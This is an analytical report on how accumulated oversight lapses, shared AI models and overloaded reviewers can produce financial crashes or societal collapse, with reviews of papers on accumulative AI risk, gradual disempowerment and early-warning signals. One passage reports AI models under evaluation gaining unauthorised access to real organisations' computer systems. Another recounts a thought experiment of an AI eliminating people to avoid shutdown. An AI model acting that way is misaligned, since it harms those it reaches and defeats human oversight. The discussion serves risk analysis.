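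Using different AI models made almost no difference to market-wide selling. Agents that disagree about shares mostly move money from one share to another, but they all sell together because their risk rules react to the same price movements. Agents that checked risk daily and traded at once produced about 1.5 to 1.9 times as much extreme selling as a traditional automated adviser with the same views that reviewed each client monthly, though the margin of error was wide. These results qualify Nagaraj and Lee's emphasis on shared foundation models, although sharing a model did matter when someone corrupted it. A false signal lowered the market by about 1% if it reached a provider serving 80% of the agents, and by 0.2% if it reached one of ten equal providers.

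*Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (Meng and Chen, 2026) reaches a more alarming conclusion with a different model. Its AI traders share some errors, and their predictions influence the prices on which developers later retrain them. Fund managers fear being wrong alone more than being wrong with everyone else. As that fear gradually grows, the market can jump from a mixture of human and AI judgement to near-uniform reliance on AI. The jump is a saddle-node bifurcation, as in the model of overloaded reviewers. Once managers rely on AI, they lose their own skill, so the market doesn't return to the mixture when the fear falls back to its old level. Without this loss of skill, the jump would be reversible.

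Meng and Chen estimate that these effects make extreme losses 18% to 54% larger. They used 99.5 million holdings that American investment managers reported to regulators between 2013 and 2024. The overlap between managers' ten largest holdings averaged 38% before late 2016 and 52% between then and 2022. Meng and Chen link this increase to AI.

That evidence only weakly supports a tipping point. A few technology companies grew enormously in those years, which would have made portfolios more alike even if nobody had used AI. Meng and Chen try to isolate AI's effect by comparing managers who had been more and less receptive to technology beforehand. But they infer the share of managers using AI partly from the growing similarity of portfolios, which is what AI use is supposed to explain. Quarterly holdings also cannot show whether traders sold together within a day, and the measures of trading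 within a day come from the model itself.

The two papers disagree partly because Meng and Chen's market contains a single risky asset. If all the traders make the same mistake about it, they can only push its price up or down. Kohli's agents can choose among 20 stocks, so making the same mistake about one company can lead them to move money into another. Kohli used real stock prices from 1990 to 2022, data on AI providers' market shares, and published estimates of how similarly models behave. But Kohli assumed the fraction of the market that agents manage, and nobody has yet observed a crash in which such agents held much of the market.

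### Would AI catch what people miss?

There is a good case that AI will make finance safer, because much of the system would otherwise go unchecked. From 2028 the FCA will supervise 60,000 firms' compliance with money-laundering rules, and The Paypers reports that the regulator is building AI tools for this work. The FCA is also developing an agent to oversee about 9,000 smaller firms that report their trades. It could not plausibly hire enough inspectors to read everything these firms send in. A tool that found half of the serious problems would be an improvement if the FCA would otherwise find only a tenth.

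Software also does not tire of repetitive messages. At Knight, a program that could recognise the 97 emails as a sign of trouble would have had almost an hour and a half to raise the alarm before the market opened. At Société Générale, a program could have compared Kerviel's explanations with one another and with the trades. Both examples rely on hindsight, and a program that watches every internal message also raises false alarms, which staff can learn to ignore too.

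At Silicon Valley Bank, better detection would probably have helped less. A 2019 examination had described the bank's funding as concentrated and potentially volatile, and examiners had known since 2021 that its plans for a cash shortage were weak. The Federal Reserve also had specialist teams producing surveillance reports, and its Office of Inspector General recommended reminding examiners what those reports were for. An AI system could have sent examiners another warning about the bonds in early 2022, but someone would still have had to make the bank sell the bonds or restore its hedges.

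## Could accumulated lapses cause a catastrophe for society as a whole?

Outside investors rescued Knight Capital within days, and a buyer took over Barings for a pound. If society as a whole failed, there might be nobody outside it to help. Philosophers call an event an *existential catastrophe* if it wipes out humanity or permanently destroys its potential to thrive. Most of the debate about whether AI could cause such a catastrophe concerns a sudden disaster, but the catastrophe might also result from smaller harms that accumulate.

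### Decisive and accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts two hypotheses about how AI could cause a catastrophe. On the *decisive* hypothesis, an AI system far more capable than people causes it abruptly. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, such a system has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and eliminates people so that they cannot switch it off. On the *accumulative* hypothesis, no AI system needs to be that powerful. Many systems cause smaller disruptions, which wear down society's ability to recover until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where greenhouse gas emissions that each seem minor add up.

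The pathway starts with different AI systems each doing limited harm in one part of society. In her illustration, set in 2040, AI-generated propaganda has made rational public debate nearly impossible, criminals break into household devices, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. These harms spread and make each other worse. As they accumulate, society becomes less able to correct itself, so each new disruption is more likely to aggravate existing problems than to lead people to fix them. Finally, a cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts lead to market crashes and riots, distrust hampers the emergency response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

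The disruptions in this story are harms rather than lapses of supervision, but lapses could allow many of them. For example, a utility might skip a security audit, or a regulator might approve a trading system without testing it. People may also give such harms too little attention. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026), a position paper, argues that harms from widespread everyday use of AI are less visible than a single catastrophic event and harder to imagine.

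The choice of trigger weakens Kasirzadeh's illustration. She argues that a modest shock could bring down a weakened society, but simultaneous blackouts on three continents would be a disaster for a healthy one too. She could answer that a healthier society would have protected its grids better and restored power sooner. But she would need to compare the effects of the same attack with and without the accumulated harms to show how much they matter.

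### Would people let it happen?

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that her model is too complex and unpredictable to be useful. She replies that the world is complex, and that regulators can learn from the model to monitor how harms in different sectors combine. But she does not estimate where any threshold lies, and she leaves building and validating a working model to future research. She sees no inherent reason to consider the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one, but even if she is right, both could be very unlikely.

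In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) criticises such scenarios for including only feedback that makes things worse, so that society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. People have fought back against disruptive technology before. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters demanded rules on the use of AI in 2023. Jedlička also expects AI to spread at different speeds under different political systems. The European Union, for example, may absorb job losses better than the United States because it has a stronger tradition of protecting workers.

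This criticism is partly unfair to Kasirzadeh. Her model allows for temporary recoveries, and in one of her examples, citizens resist government surveillance and the government responds by increasing it. However, she does not explain why resistance should usually backfire. If voters and unions often succeed in getting dangerous systems fixed or withdrawn, disruptions may never accumulate enough to cause a collapse.

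Resistance does not guarantee safety either. Jedlička acknowledges the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived. He also thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could cause a sudden social upheaval, which he calls a *social singularity*, before anyone builds such AI. Conflict over AI might therefore be the final trigger of a collapse.

### Do lapses in different sectors add up?

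In the hospital with 100 daily checks, missed checks added up because a single duty team had to make up for all of them. A misread mammogram and an unexamined loan do not put pressure on the same team, but lapses in different sectors can still add up if the sectors draw on the same reserve, such as a government's money or emergency staff. They can also add up if one sector depends on another, as hospitals and payment systems depend on electricity.

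Suppose a society has five essential services and can cope with losing two at once, but not three. If each is out of action 1% of the time, independently of the others, three or more will be out together for an average of about five minutes a year. If lapses in maintenance slow repairs, so that each service is out 5% of the time, the overlap grows to about ten hours a year. Separate lapses can therefore add up even if no failure causes another, because longer outages are more likely to overlap. The increase is more than a hundredfold, but it is gradual, as it is for errors when several checks each get worse.

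A shared weakness can do as much damage by itself. Suppose each service still fails separately only 1% of the time, but all five use the same software, and a fault in it stops them all for another 0.1% of the time. That fault alone adds nearly nine hours a year when all five are down. For society as a whole, a small lapse in something every sector uses may matter more than separate large lapses in each sector.

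AI developers could be such a shared weakness, since many institutions use models from the same few companies. One of them, Anthropic, reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that models it was testing had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' computer systems, after a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner that ran the tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published that August, says that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence where it needed several, and had not monitored outside tests closely enough. It had also created training tasks faster than it could vet them, and reviewers had wrongly dismissed some warnings about flawed tasks, which Anthropic suspects contributed to the models' behaviour. The company later found a fourth incident, and all four had occurred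 in tests built by the same partner. The account therefore mainly describes one shared cause that persisted because other checks were missing, rather than many small lapses building up to a limit. It is the company's own account, though METR, an independent evaluation organisation, has agreed to investigate. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, complained in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for about three months, and that the company had begun its review only after its rival OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The complaint is fair, but it also shows that OpenAI's failure led Anthropic to discover its own, which is the kind of correction that Jedlička finds missing from the scenarios.

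### Why would a collapse be permanent?

Kasirzadeh also considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before and humanity survived. She replies that the modern world is far more closely connected than any earlier civilisation, and cites COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains around the world.

Close connections could spread a collapse, but that doesn't mean it would be permanent. COVID-19 killed millions of people, yet trade and production recovered within a few years. Connections can also aid recovery, because a country whose factories still work can send spare parts and engineers to one whose factories have stopped.

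Hysteresis could make it harder for society to recover from a collapse, but not impossible. The manager of the overloaded reviewers could still reverse their collapse by taking enough cases out of the queue, and a society could also recover if someone could make a large enough change. The collapse might be permanent if it hit every region at once and the survivors no longer had the skills or equipment to rebuild. If AI spreads as unevenly as Jedlička expects, some regions would probably depend on it less and be better able to help the others.

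Kasirzadeh offers no evidence on how societies recover from severe collapses, so this is the weakest step in her argument. Even a collapse that killed hundreds of millions of people and took two centuries to repair would not count as an existential catastrophe if humanity eventually regained its potential. Kasirzadeh mentions a weaker version of her hypothesis, accumulative *catastrophic* risk, which her argument supports better because this version does not require the collapse to be permanent.

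### Losing control without a collapse

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how humanity could permanently lose its influence without any abrupt failure. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. In the United States, workers receive about 60% of national output as pay, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of output. Governments need people to pay taxes, run offices and serve in the army, and these people can refuse to cooperate. If AI systems did most of this work, institutions would have less reason to look after people. Governments that live on oil revenue already depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them.

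Such a catastrophe could happen without any AI system seizing power. Companies that insist on human decisions may lose business to companies that let AI decide faster, and governments may similarly fear falling behind their rivals. Attempts to protect people in one area can also weaken them in another. For example, if a government taxed AI companies and paid every citizen an income, citizens would depend for their money on a government that no longer depended on their taxes.

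Kulveit and colleagues explain better than Kasirzadeh why the loss might be permanent. People correct bad institutions by voting, striking, protesting or refusing orders, and in this scenario those methods stop working. But the argument assumes that AI can replace people almost everywhere, including in the police and the army. Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues give little attention to revolt because they expect AI-equipped security forces to suppress it. Kulveit and colleagues leave the question of where the tipping points lie to further research.

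Supervisory lapses also matter less in this argument. Kulveit and colleagues point out that society could drift away from human interests even if every AI system followed its instructions. A bank that lets a model decide on loans because it is more accurate than the loan officers has not necessarily skipped a check. If thousands of institutions made similar decisions, inspectors might find nothing wrong at any of them, while people had less and less say over the economy as a whole.

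Different evidence would support each account.

| What to observe | Accumulating disruptions | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Essential services | Fail more often or take longer to repair | Keep working, and may improve |
| A shock as large as an earlier one | Does more damage and spreads further | Need not do more damage |
| People's share of income and major decisions | May fall, but need not | Falls over time |
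| Attempts by voters to reverse a policy | May fail because institutions are in disorder | Fail although institutions work well |

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking people's influence by measuring AI's share of national output, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of legislation, since people cannot easily influence laws they do not understand. But these measures alone would not distinguish their account from Kasirzadeh's, because her scenario also includes mass unemployment and heavy dependence on AI.

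How services respond to shocks would be more informative. Suppose workers' share of national income falls from 60% to 40% over ten years. If a storm that used to cut off a city's electricity for two days now cuts it off for two weeks, and also shuts down payments and hospitals, this supports Kasirzadeh's account. If the city recovers as quickly as before, but its residents can no longer get anyone to change how the grid is run, this supports gradual disempowerment. Ten years without a serious storm would provide little evidence for either account.

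Both accounts could also be correct. After leaving the grid to AI systems for a generation, people might no longer know how to run it themselves. If a collapse then disabled those systems, recovery would be much harder. Gradual disempowerment could therefore help explain why a collapse would be permanent, which Kasirzadeh's argument does not explain.

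## Can an approaching threshold be detected in time?

If a collapse is hard to reverse, managers need advance warning, and their ordinary figures may not provide it. In the backlog example, the review team lost most of its safety margin while its queue still looked manageable. Researchers who study lakes, climates and markets have looked for a warning sign that works even when nobody knows where the threshold is.

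### Slower recovery from small shocks

The best-known candidate for a warning sign is *critical slowing down*, which Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009) reviewed in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*. As a system approaches a tipping point, it recovers more slowly from small shocks, and at the tipping point it stops recovering.

Suppose that a few extra cases push the team's queue above its stable level. If cases arrive at a share u of the most the team can handle, the excess shrinks at a rate of

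2√(1 − u) per hour

This is also the distance between the stable level and the tipping point, so in this model the speed of recovery is proportional to the safety margin. Scheffer and colleagues derive the same relation for a similar simple model and report that it is often nearly proportional in more realistic ones.

A manager could test recovery by adding a few cases and timing how long the queue takes to settle. She may not need to, because small shocks happen all the time. When the queue recovers slowly, the effect of one shock is still there when the next arrives. Each hour's queue then resembles the previous hour's more closely (its *autocorrelation* rises), and the fluctuations grow. If a shock arrives every hour, and a share a of any excess remains an hour later, then

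autocorrelation = a
variance = s² / (1 − a²)

where s is the standard deviation of the shocks. The table assumes that s is two cases.

| Arrivals per hour | Hours to clear about 63% of a small excess | Correlation between one hour's queue and the next | Standard deviation of the queue, in cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 1 | 0.37 | 2.2 |
| 96 | 2.5 | 0.67 | 2.7 |
| 99 | 5 | 0.82 | 3.5 |

A manager who counted the queue only once a day would miss the rise in autocorrelation, because even at 99 cases an hour, less than 1% of an excess remains after 24 hours.

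The signal has worked in a field experiment. *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) describes how researchers gradually added top predators to a lake over three years and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signs appeared more than a year before the food web finished changing, but it was already reorganising when they appeared.

### What happened before stock-market crashes

In *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical Transitions*, Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues (2016) looked for the same signs in share prices. They used the Dow Jones index for the crashes of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008, and added two other American and two European indices for the more recent crashes. For each crash, they analysed the 1,000 trading days (about four years) ending at the market's peak, so that the fall itself could not affect the result.

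They removed the long-term trend and calculated the autocorrelation and variance of what remained in a moving 500-day window. They then used Kendall's τ to measure how steadily each figure had risen over the final 250 days. τ equals 1 if every value is higher than all the earlier ones, and is close to 0 if there is no trend.

Autocorrelation showed little or no trend before any of the crashes, but variance rose, most clearly in the Dow Jones. Bigger shocks could explain this pattern because, under the variance formula, they increase variance without raising autocorrelation, whereas slower market recovery raises both. Guttal and colleagues conclude that the markets were probably still far from a tipping point when increasingly large shocks caused the crashes. That inference depends on a simple model, and other researchers disagree. *Flickering in Information Spreading Precedes Critical Transitions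 in Financial Markets*, for example, treats crashes as tipping points.

Rising variability might still be a useful warning, whatever causes it. Guttal and colleagues searched 115 years of Dow Jones data and found sixteen periods when variability rose very steadily (τ above 0.9). They count nine of these as warnings and seven as false alarms. The count of nine may be generous, since only five of those periods came before one of the four major crashes. The other four came before lesser crises, such as the 1973 oil shock, and some lesser crisis will often follow a signal by chance.

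The warnings were also poorly timed. Based on the listed dates, they began anywhere from two months to more than four years before the crisis. An investor who sold in December 1995, when the signal for the dot-com crash began, would have missed most of the boom.

### False alarms

Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, measured how often rising variance gives a false alarm. For each of three records, they fitted one model of a stable system and one of a system approaching a tipping point. They then simulated each model 500 times and checked how well the trend in variance distinguished the two.

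| Record | Observations | False alarms when the signal catches 90% of approaching collapses | Approaching collapses caught when false alarms are limited to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 49% | 25% |
| Water fleas in a laboratory | 16 | 81% | 5% |
| Antarctic ice core | 121 | 93% | 5% |

Suppose that 5 out of 100 hospital departments are approaching a tipping point, and the signal works as well as it did for the simulated population. If the signal is sensitive enough to detect 90% of those departments, it will raise four or five correct alarms and about 47 false ones. Managers who investigated every alarm would soon stop taking the alarms seriously.

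Boettiger and Hastings also compared how well the two models fitted the data. This method made no errors on the ice core, but on the simulated population it gave slightly more false alarms than variance did (55%) when it was set to catch 90% of collapses. These were favourable tests, because the simulated systems behaved largely as the method assumed.

Studying only systems that collapsed makes the signal look more reliable than it is. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012) reports simulations in which some systems collapsed purely by chance, yet their records could show the same rising trends as those of systems approaching a tipping point.

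### Short records and sudden shocks

A warning may also need more data than anyone has time to collect. In *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) simulated a honeybee colony and found that a year of data gave no lasting, statistically significant warning signal, however often they sampled it. Such a signal took about 1,600 days of data to appear, but mites and the virus they carry can destroy a colony within one or two years.

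They then examined temperatures from ten real hives in northern Italy. Five had mites and collapsed, and five received treatment and survived. They scored how well each indicator separated the two groups by its area under the curve, the measure used for the sepsis model, on which random guessing scores 0.5. Variance scored 0.32 with daily averages and 0.53 with readings every 20 minutes, while autocorrelation scored 0.48 and 0.38 respectively. A fall in average temperature did best, with 0.57 and 0.66, but ten hives are too few to establish any of these figures firmly.

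The manager of the review team would have a similar problem. If she had 40 hourly counts at 75 cases an hour and another 40 at 96, she should expect the two autocorrelations to differ by about 0.3, but the margin of error would be nearly 0.4.

A large enough shock can also push a system past its tipping point even when it starts far from it. At 75 cases an hour, the team shows no sign of slowing down, yet a long enough surge still makes it collapse. Boettiger and Hastings add that a system can cross without gradual warning because of a chance fluctuation, or because conditions change too fast for a trend to appear. *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals* (2021) reports an experiment on speed, using a heated laboratory device that starts to produce strong, regular sound waves above a threshold. The faster the experimenters drove the device towards the threshold, the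 less warning they had.

Some thresholds involve no feedback, so a system may not recover more slowly from shocks as it approaches them. For example, bad loans can use up a bank's capital without this warning. Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013), in *Early warning signals*, point out that slower recovery does not always precede an abrupt change or lead to one. The bank's supervisors would do better to value the loans and see how much capital is left.

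### Do near misses predict disasters?

Many organisations count near misses instead. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, claimed that for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. Safety managers have often taken this to mean that reducing small accidents will reduce large ones in proportion.

Later evidence does not support a fixed ratio. In 1969 Frank Bird, another insurance researcher, analysed about 1.75 million accident reports and found 10 minor injuries and 600 near misses for each serious injury. Small and large accidents can also have different causes, so preventing falls does little to prevent explosions. After an explosion killed 15 workers at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, an independent panel found that BP had mistaken its improving record on personal injuries for evidence that its industrial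 processes were safe.

The ratio of near misses to harmful errors can also change because the checks are getting worse. Suppose a prescription goes through four independent checks, and an error counts as a near miss if only the last check catches it. When each check misses 5% of errors, there are 19 near misses for every error that reaches a patient. When each misses 20%, there are only four. A hospital that still used the old ratio to estimate harm from its near misses would greatly underestimate it. A fixed ratio is least reliable near a threshold, where harm stops being proportional to lapses.

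A fall in reported near misses may mean only that staff are reporting a smaller share of them. Suppose a ward has 200 near misses a month and staff report 30% of them, or 60. A year later the ward is busier and has 300 near misses a month, but staff have time to report only 15%, or 45. Near misses have risen by half, yet a manager who sees only the reports would think the ward had improved. Punishing people for what they report, or rewarding wards with few reports, will reduce reporting further. Reports also leave out any errors that nobody noticed.

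### Testing reviewers with known errors

An organisation can insert known errors and count how many its reviewers catch, instead of relying on reports. Many airports do this with *threat image projection*, in which software occasionally adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. The results can show changes within a single shift. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, cites a study in which screeners' detection rate fell by 2% after ten minutes of heavy work and then declined faster.

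The main difficulty is the number of tests. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from p₁ to p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, an organisation needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

test errors in each period. For a fall from 90% to 80%, that is about 200 before and 200 after. For a fall from 90% to 85%, it is nearly 700. With only 50 in each period, the organisation would detect the larger fall less than a third of the time.

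Suppose an analyst reviews 40 files a day and one of them is a test. She needs 200 working days to complete 200 tests, which is too slow to catch a fall in her performance early. A team of 20 can complete them in ten days, but the result is a team average and may hide one analyst who has stopped reading the files. If each test takes ten minutes, the 200 tests use about 33 hours of the team's time. Most banks can spare those hours, but a team already near its tipping point cannot, and the tests add to its load.

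The tests must also resemble real errors. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends using a large, representative set of test images and accounting for how difficult each one is. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger point out in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that some inserted threats look artificial. If screeners learn to recognise the fakes, they may catch every test and still miss real bombs. Reviewers of AI output are harder to test, because testers can't deliberately insert a kind of mistake they don't know the model makes.

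Frequent tests also make errors less rare, so the prevalence effect should help reviewers find more of the real ones. But the catch rate may fall if the tests stop.

Testing reviewers with planted errors could damage their trust, because they may feel that their employer is trying to trick them. They may also dismiss a strange but genuine case as another test. An organisation can reduce these problems by telling staff in advance that it plants errors, revealing each one as soon as the reviewer has decided, and using the results to adjust workloads instead of punishing individuals. It also needs a reliable way to remove the planted errors, since a fictitious prescription that reached a patient would be worse than the lapse it was supposed to measure.

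### Looking for patterns across cases

A reviewer who works on one case at a time may be unable to see that errors are becoming more common. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes *real-time oversight*, which corrects individual outputs, from *systemic oversight*, which looks for patterns across many cases. It adds *compliance oversight*, in which regulators and compliance officers enforce legal and contractual duties.

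One example is software that marks suspected bleeding on head CT scans. In real-time oversight, a radiologist compares the software's marks with the scan and the patient's condition, and overrides the software if it is wrong. In systemic oversight, senior radiologists, safety staff and the system's designers watch for changes in the number of alerts, clusters of disagreement between radiologists and the software, and unusual reporting times. They can restrict the software to certain patients, have it retrained or suspend it.

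Suppose that each of five radiologists normally overrides the software twice a month, and a fault doubles that to four. Each radiologist would have four or more overrides in about one normal month out of seven, so none has much reason to worry. Their combined total rises from 10 to 20, and a total that high would occur by chance in fewer than one normal month in 200.

Pooling cases can also hide a problem. If the software gets worse at finding small bleeds and better at finding large ones, its overall accuracy may not change. Gaube and colleagues list this among the ways systemic oversight can fail, along with incomplete records, unclear responsibility and the normalisation of deviance. They tested their framework by filling in a template for CT diagnosis, hiring, air traffic control and automated insulin delivery. The hiring template revealed that two official overseers might each leave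 the work to the other. They did not test whether organisations that use the framework catch more errors.

A supervisor will probably need several indicators to judge how close a threshold is, because any one of them can look healthy when the system isn't.

| Indicator | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Backlog age (how long cases have been waiting) | Work is arriving faster than people can clear it | It improves if reviewers approve cases without reading them |
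| Review time per case | Reviewers are rushing | It also falls when cases get easier or reviewers get better tools |
| Override rate (how often people reject the AI's output) | A fall may mean automation bias, and a rise may mean a faulty model | It also falls when the model improves |
| Catch rate for inserted errors | How well reviewers find known kinds of error | Reviewers may recognise the tests, and unknown kinds of error are missing from them |
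| Shared dependencies (models, data, suppliers and staff that several checks rely on) | Which checks could fail together | A list does not show how likely a joint failure is, and may omit a supplier's own suppliers |

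## What keeps small lapses from combining?

A manager who sees her team's backlog ageing will probably ask everyone to work harder. This often works, but not if the team is past its tipping point, and it doesn't fix a faulty model that every reviewer relies on. Each remedy acts on a particular mechanism, and most can make another worse.

### Why trying harder can fail

Rudolph and Repenning point out that, below the tipping point, a little more effort keeps clearing a few more interruptions, so people become confident that it always will. Stress also narrows their attention, which makes them less likely to notice a collapse as it gets closer.

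Extra effort helps little in the earlier illustration, where a review team receives 75 cases an hour and collapses if more than 150 are waiting. If everyone works 10% harder at every level of stress, the tipping point rises only to about 156. With 160 cases waiting, the team would clear 70 an hour instead of 64, still fewer than the 75 that arrive.

Stopping to rethink can be worse under overload, because work keeps arriving while people think. With 140 cases waiting, the review team is still recovering, but if it holds a ten-minute meeting, another 12 or 13 cases arrive and push it past the tipping point. Experts on unfamiliar emergencies often advise people to step back and question their assumptions, and Rudolph and Repenning accept this advice for new kinds of problem.

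Rudolph and Repenning recommend making rules in advance and following them without question. Teams on Everest often fix a time at which every climber must turn back, even if they are just short of the summit, because thin air impairs judgement. Climbers can debate the time at base camp but not on the day of the climb. Rudolph and Repenning cite a disaster in which nine people died after climbers broke such rules.

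A fixed rule may be wrong for a problem nobody foresaw, and many crises are unfamiliar and also overload the people handling them. For such crises, the paper offers only preliminary observations of trainee doctors in simulated emergencies. When instructors made the trainees think aloud and list four or five symptoms and possible explanations, the trainees often found a better solution in less than two minutes. With a pause that short, the review team would get through two or three fewer cases.

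### Keeping the backlog down

A team can also stop taking on work. Rudolph and Repenning describe a night on an aircraft carrier when five planes were waiting to land, three of them with mechanical trouble. The crew eventually sent the worst affected plane, worth at least $38 million, to an airfield on land. It ran out of fuel on the way and was lost, but both pilots ejected safely and the other planes landed without incident. Earlier researchers had treated the night as a failure of coordination. Rudolph and Repenning think the diversion may have prevented something worse, though nobody can check this.

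If the review team has 160 cases waiting, closing its intake for nine minutes brings the queue below the tipping point of 150, and it then shrinks without further help. Keeping intake closed until the queue returns to its usual 50 takes about 75 minutes, and the team turns away 93 cases in that time. If these all return at once, the queue jumps to 143, just short of the tipping point. Sending them to another team helps only if that team has spare capacity.

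The manager also has to know when to close the intake. Rudolph and Repenning suggest watching for a growing backlog and output that first rises and then falls. They say this pattern still needs testing. In the illustration, output starts to fall at 100 waiting cases, which leaves her 50 more cases before the tipping point.

A limit on open items makes the decision for her. If the team accepts no new case while 100 are waiting, it cannot reach 150. She can derive a stricter limit from *Little's law*, a standard result about queues:

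average number of open cases = cases completed per hour × average hours each stays open

If the team completes 75 cases an hour and each should take an hour on average, it should have about 75 open at a time. Factories have long limited unfinished work in this way. In supervision, staff could get around the limit by approving cases without reading them or by keeping an unofficial queue, much as hospital staff hid free beds.

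Deadlines help with findings that nobody follows up, such as the liquidity weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank. Under an escalation rule, an overdue finding automatically goes to someone more senior. But when staff are overloaded, this can overload their manager too. If 200 findings fall due each month, a senior manager receives ten when 5% are late, but eighty when her staff are so busy that 40% are late. Escalation would also have done little at Barings, where senior executives already had the auditors' report. A better last step is a consequence that takes effect without anyone's attention, such as a trading limit that falls until someone resolves the finding.

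Spare capacity widens the safety margin before trouble starts. The best evidence is the German study that linked very full hospital departments to more deaths, though the researchers did not assign spare beds at random. The drawback is that staff and beds stand idle much of the time, which tempts managers to use them.

Capacity grows more slowly than the number of staff, because people have to coordinate. Suppose each reviewer spends 1% of her time coordinating with each colleague. Ten reviewers then do the work of 9.1, and twenty do the work of 16.2. People who join during a crisis also need briefing from their busiest colleagues.

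### Reducing shared causes

Using different AI models is the most tested remedy for shared errors, and the gains have been modest. Hossain and colleagues found that even leading models from different companies made many of the same errors. Neither their study nor Song's took place in a working hospital or bank.

How an institution divides the work between models also matters. It can run two models on every case, which catches more errors but costs more, or give half the cases to each. Suppose each model has a 5% chance of a serious fault in a given year, independently of the other. A hospital that uses one model has a 5% chance of losing all its AI checks. If it splits the cases between two, that chance falls to 0.25%, but the chance of losing at least half the checks rises to 9.75%. The split makes the hospital much safer if it can cope with losing half its checks. If it can cope with losing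 a third of its checks but not half, the split nearly doubles its risk of a breakdown. Two products from different vendors may also run on the same underlying model, in which case splitting the cases between them achieves little.

Another remedy is to have the reviewer record her own opinion before she sees the model's. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* recommends this for courts that use AI risk scores. A judge would enter her reasoning first, and the software would then prompt her to reconcile any difference from the score. *Beyond Automation*, by Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues (2026), similarly argues that oversight in medicine requires independent judgement and not merely a person's presence. Neither paper reports a trial. The closest evidence is from Shi and colleagues, whose panels were worse at catching a model's errors after seeing its suggestions,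 though the comparison was not randomised.

If a reviewer has to record her own judgement before seeing the model's answer, she loses much of the time that AI is supposed to save, because she has to examine every case unaided. When she is busy, she may type "normal" just to unlock the answer. But the software would at least record how often she changed her mind, which a signed report does not show.

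In theory, regular work without AI should preserve skills. For this reason, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines in 2013 to have pilots fly manually more often. The Polish colonoscopy study gives some reason for doubt. Doctors there still did nearly half of their examinations without the software, yet their detection rate in those examinations fell. Either they lost skill despite this much unaided practice, or the rate fell because of their heavier workload, in which case the study is not evidence about whether such practice works.

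Working without AI can also harm patients. At the detection rates in one of the colonoscopy trials, a clinic that switched the software off for one patient in ten would find adenomas in about 14 fewer patients per 1,000. Practising on old cases avoids this harm but takes staff time.

### Stopping a failure from spreading

Separating systems stops a fault from reaching all of them, but it can also stop them from helping each other. The fibre-bundle reviewers coped better when they shared a queue, and a crowded hospital may need its neighbours' beds. So it makes sense to separate whatever carries faults, such as passwords and software permissions, but keep sharing staff and beds.

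The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of financial authorities internationally, recommends this sort of separation for AI. Its draft *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, published in June 2026, advises financial firms to divide their most valuable computer systems into segments, give AI agents only the permissions they need, and limit agents' contact with other systems until the firm is confident that such contact is safe. The theory of contagion supports this advice, but nobody has measured how much following it reduces failures among AI agents at working banks.

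Staged rollout limits how many people a faulty update can affect. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to customers around the world, and about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes. If CrowdStrike had sent the update to 1% of those machines first, about 85,000 would have crashed, and it could have stopped the release there. CrowdStrike later introduced staged releases for such updates.

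Slow rollouts work less well for faults that take time to appear. If a new model harms one patient in 1,000, a hospital must use it on about 3,000 patients before there is a 95% chance that it has harmed even one, and someone then has to connect the injury with the model. A missed cancer may go undetected for years. Slow rollouts also leave security holes open for longer, and the FSB warns in its draft that AI is shortening the time firms have to close them.

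### Circuit breakers

A *circuit breaker* stops an activity automatically when some measure passes a limit. China introduced one for its stock market on 4 January 2016, based on the CSI 300 index of large companies. The market hit the breaker's two limits that day and again on 7 January, when it closed within half an hour of opening. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening.

| | China, January 2016 | United States, March 2020 |
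|---|---|---|
| First pause | 15 minutes, after a 5% fall | 15 minutes, after a 7% fall |
| Second pause | None | 15 minutes, after a 13% fall |
| Market closes for the day | After a 7% fall | After a 20% fall |
| What happened | Closed on two of its first four trading days | Paused on four days without reaching the second limit |

The Chinese breaker may have sped up the selling through a *magnet effect*. An investor who wants to sell this week and expects the market to close in a few minutes has a reason to sell immediately, and if enough investors do so, they cause the closure they feared. After the first pause, prices had to fall only two more percentage points before trading ended for the day, and on 7 January this took a few minutes at most.

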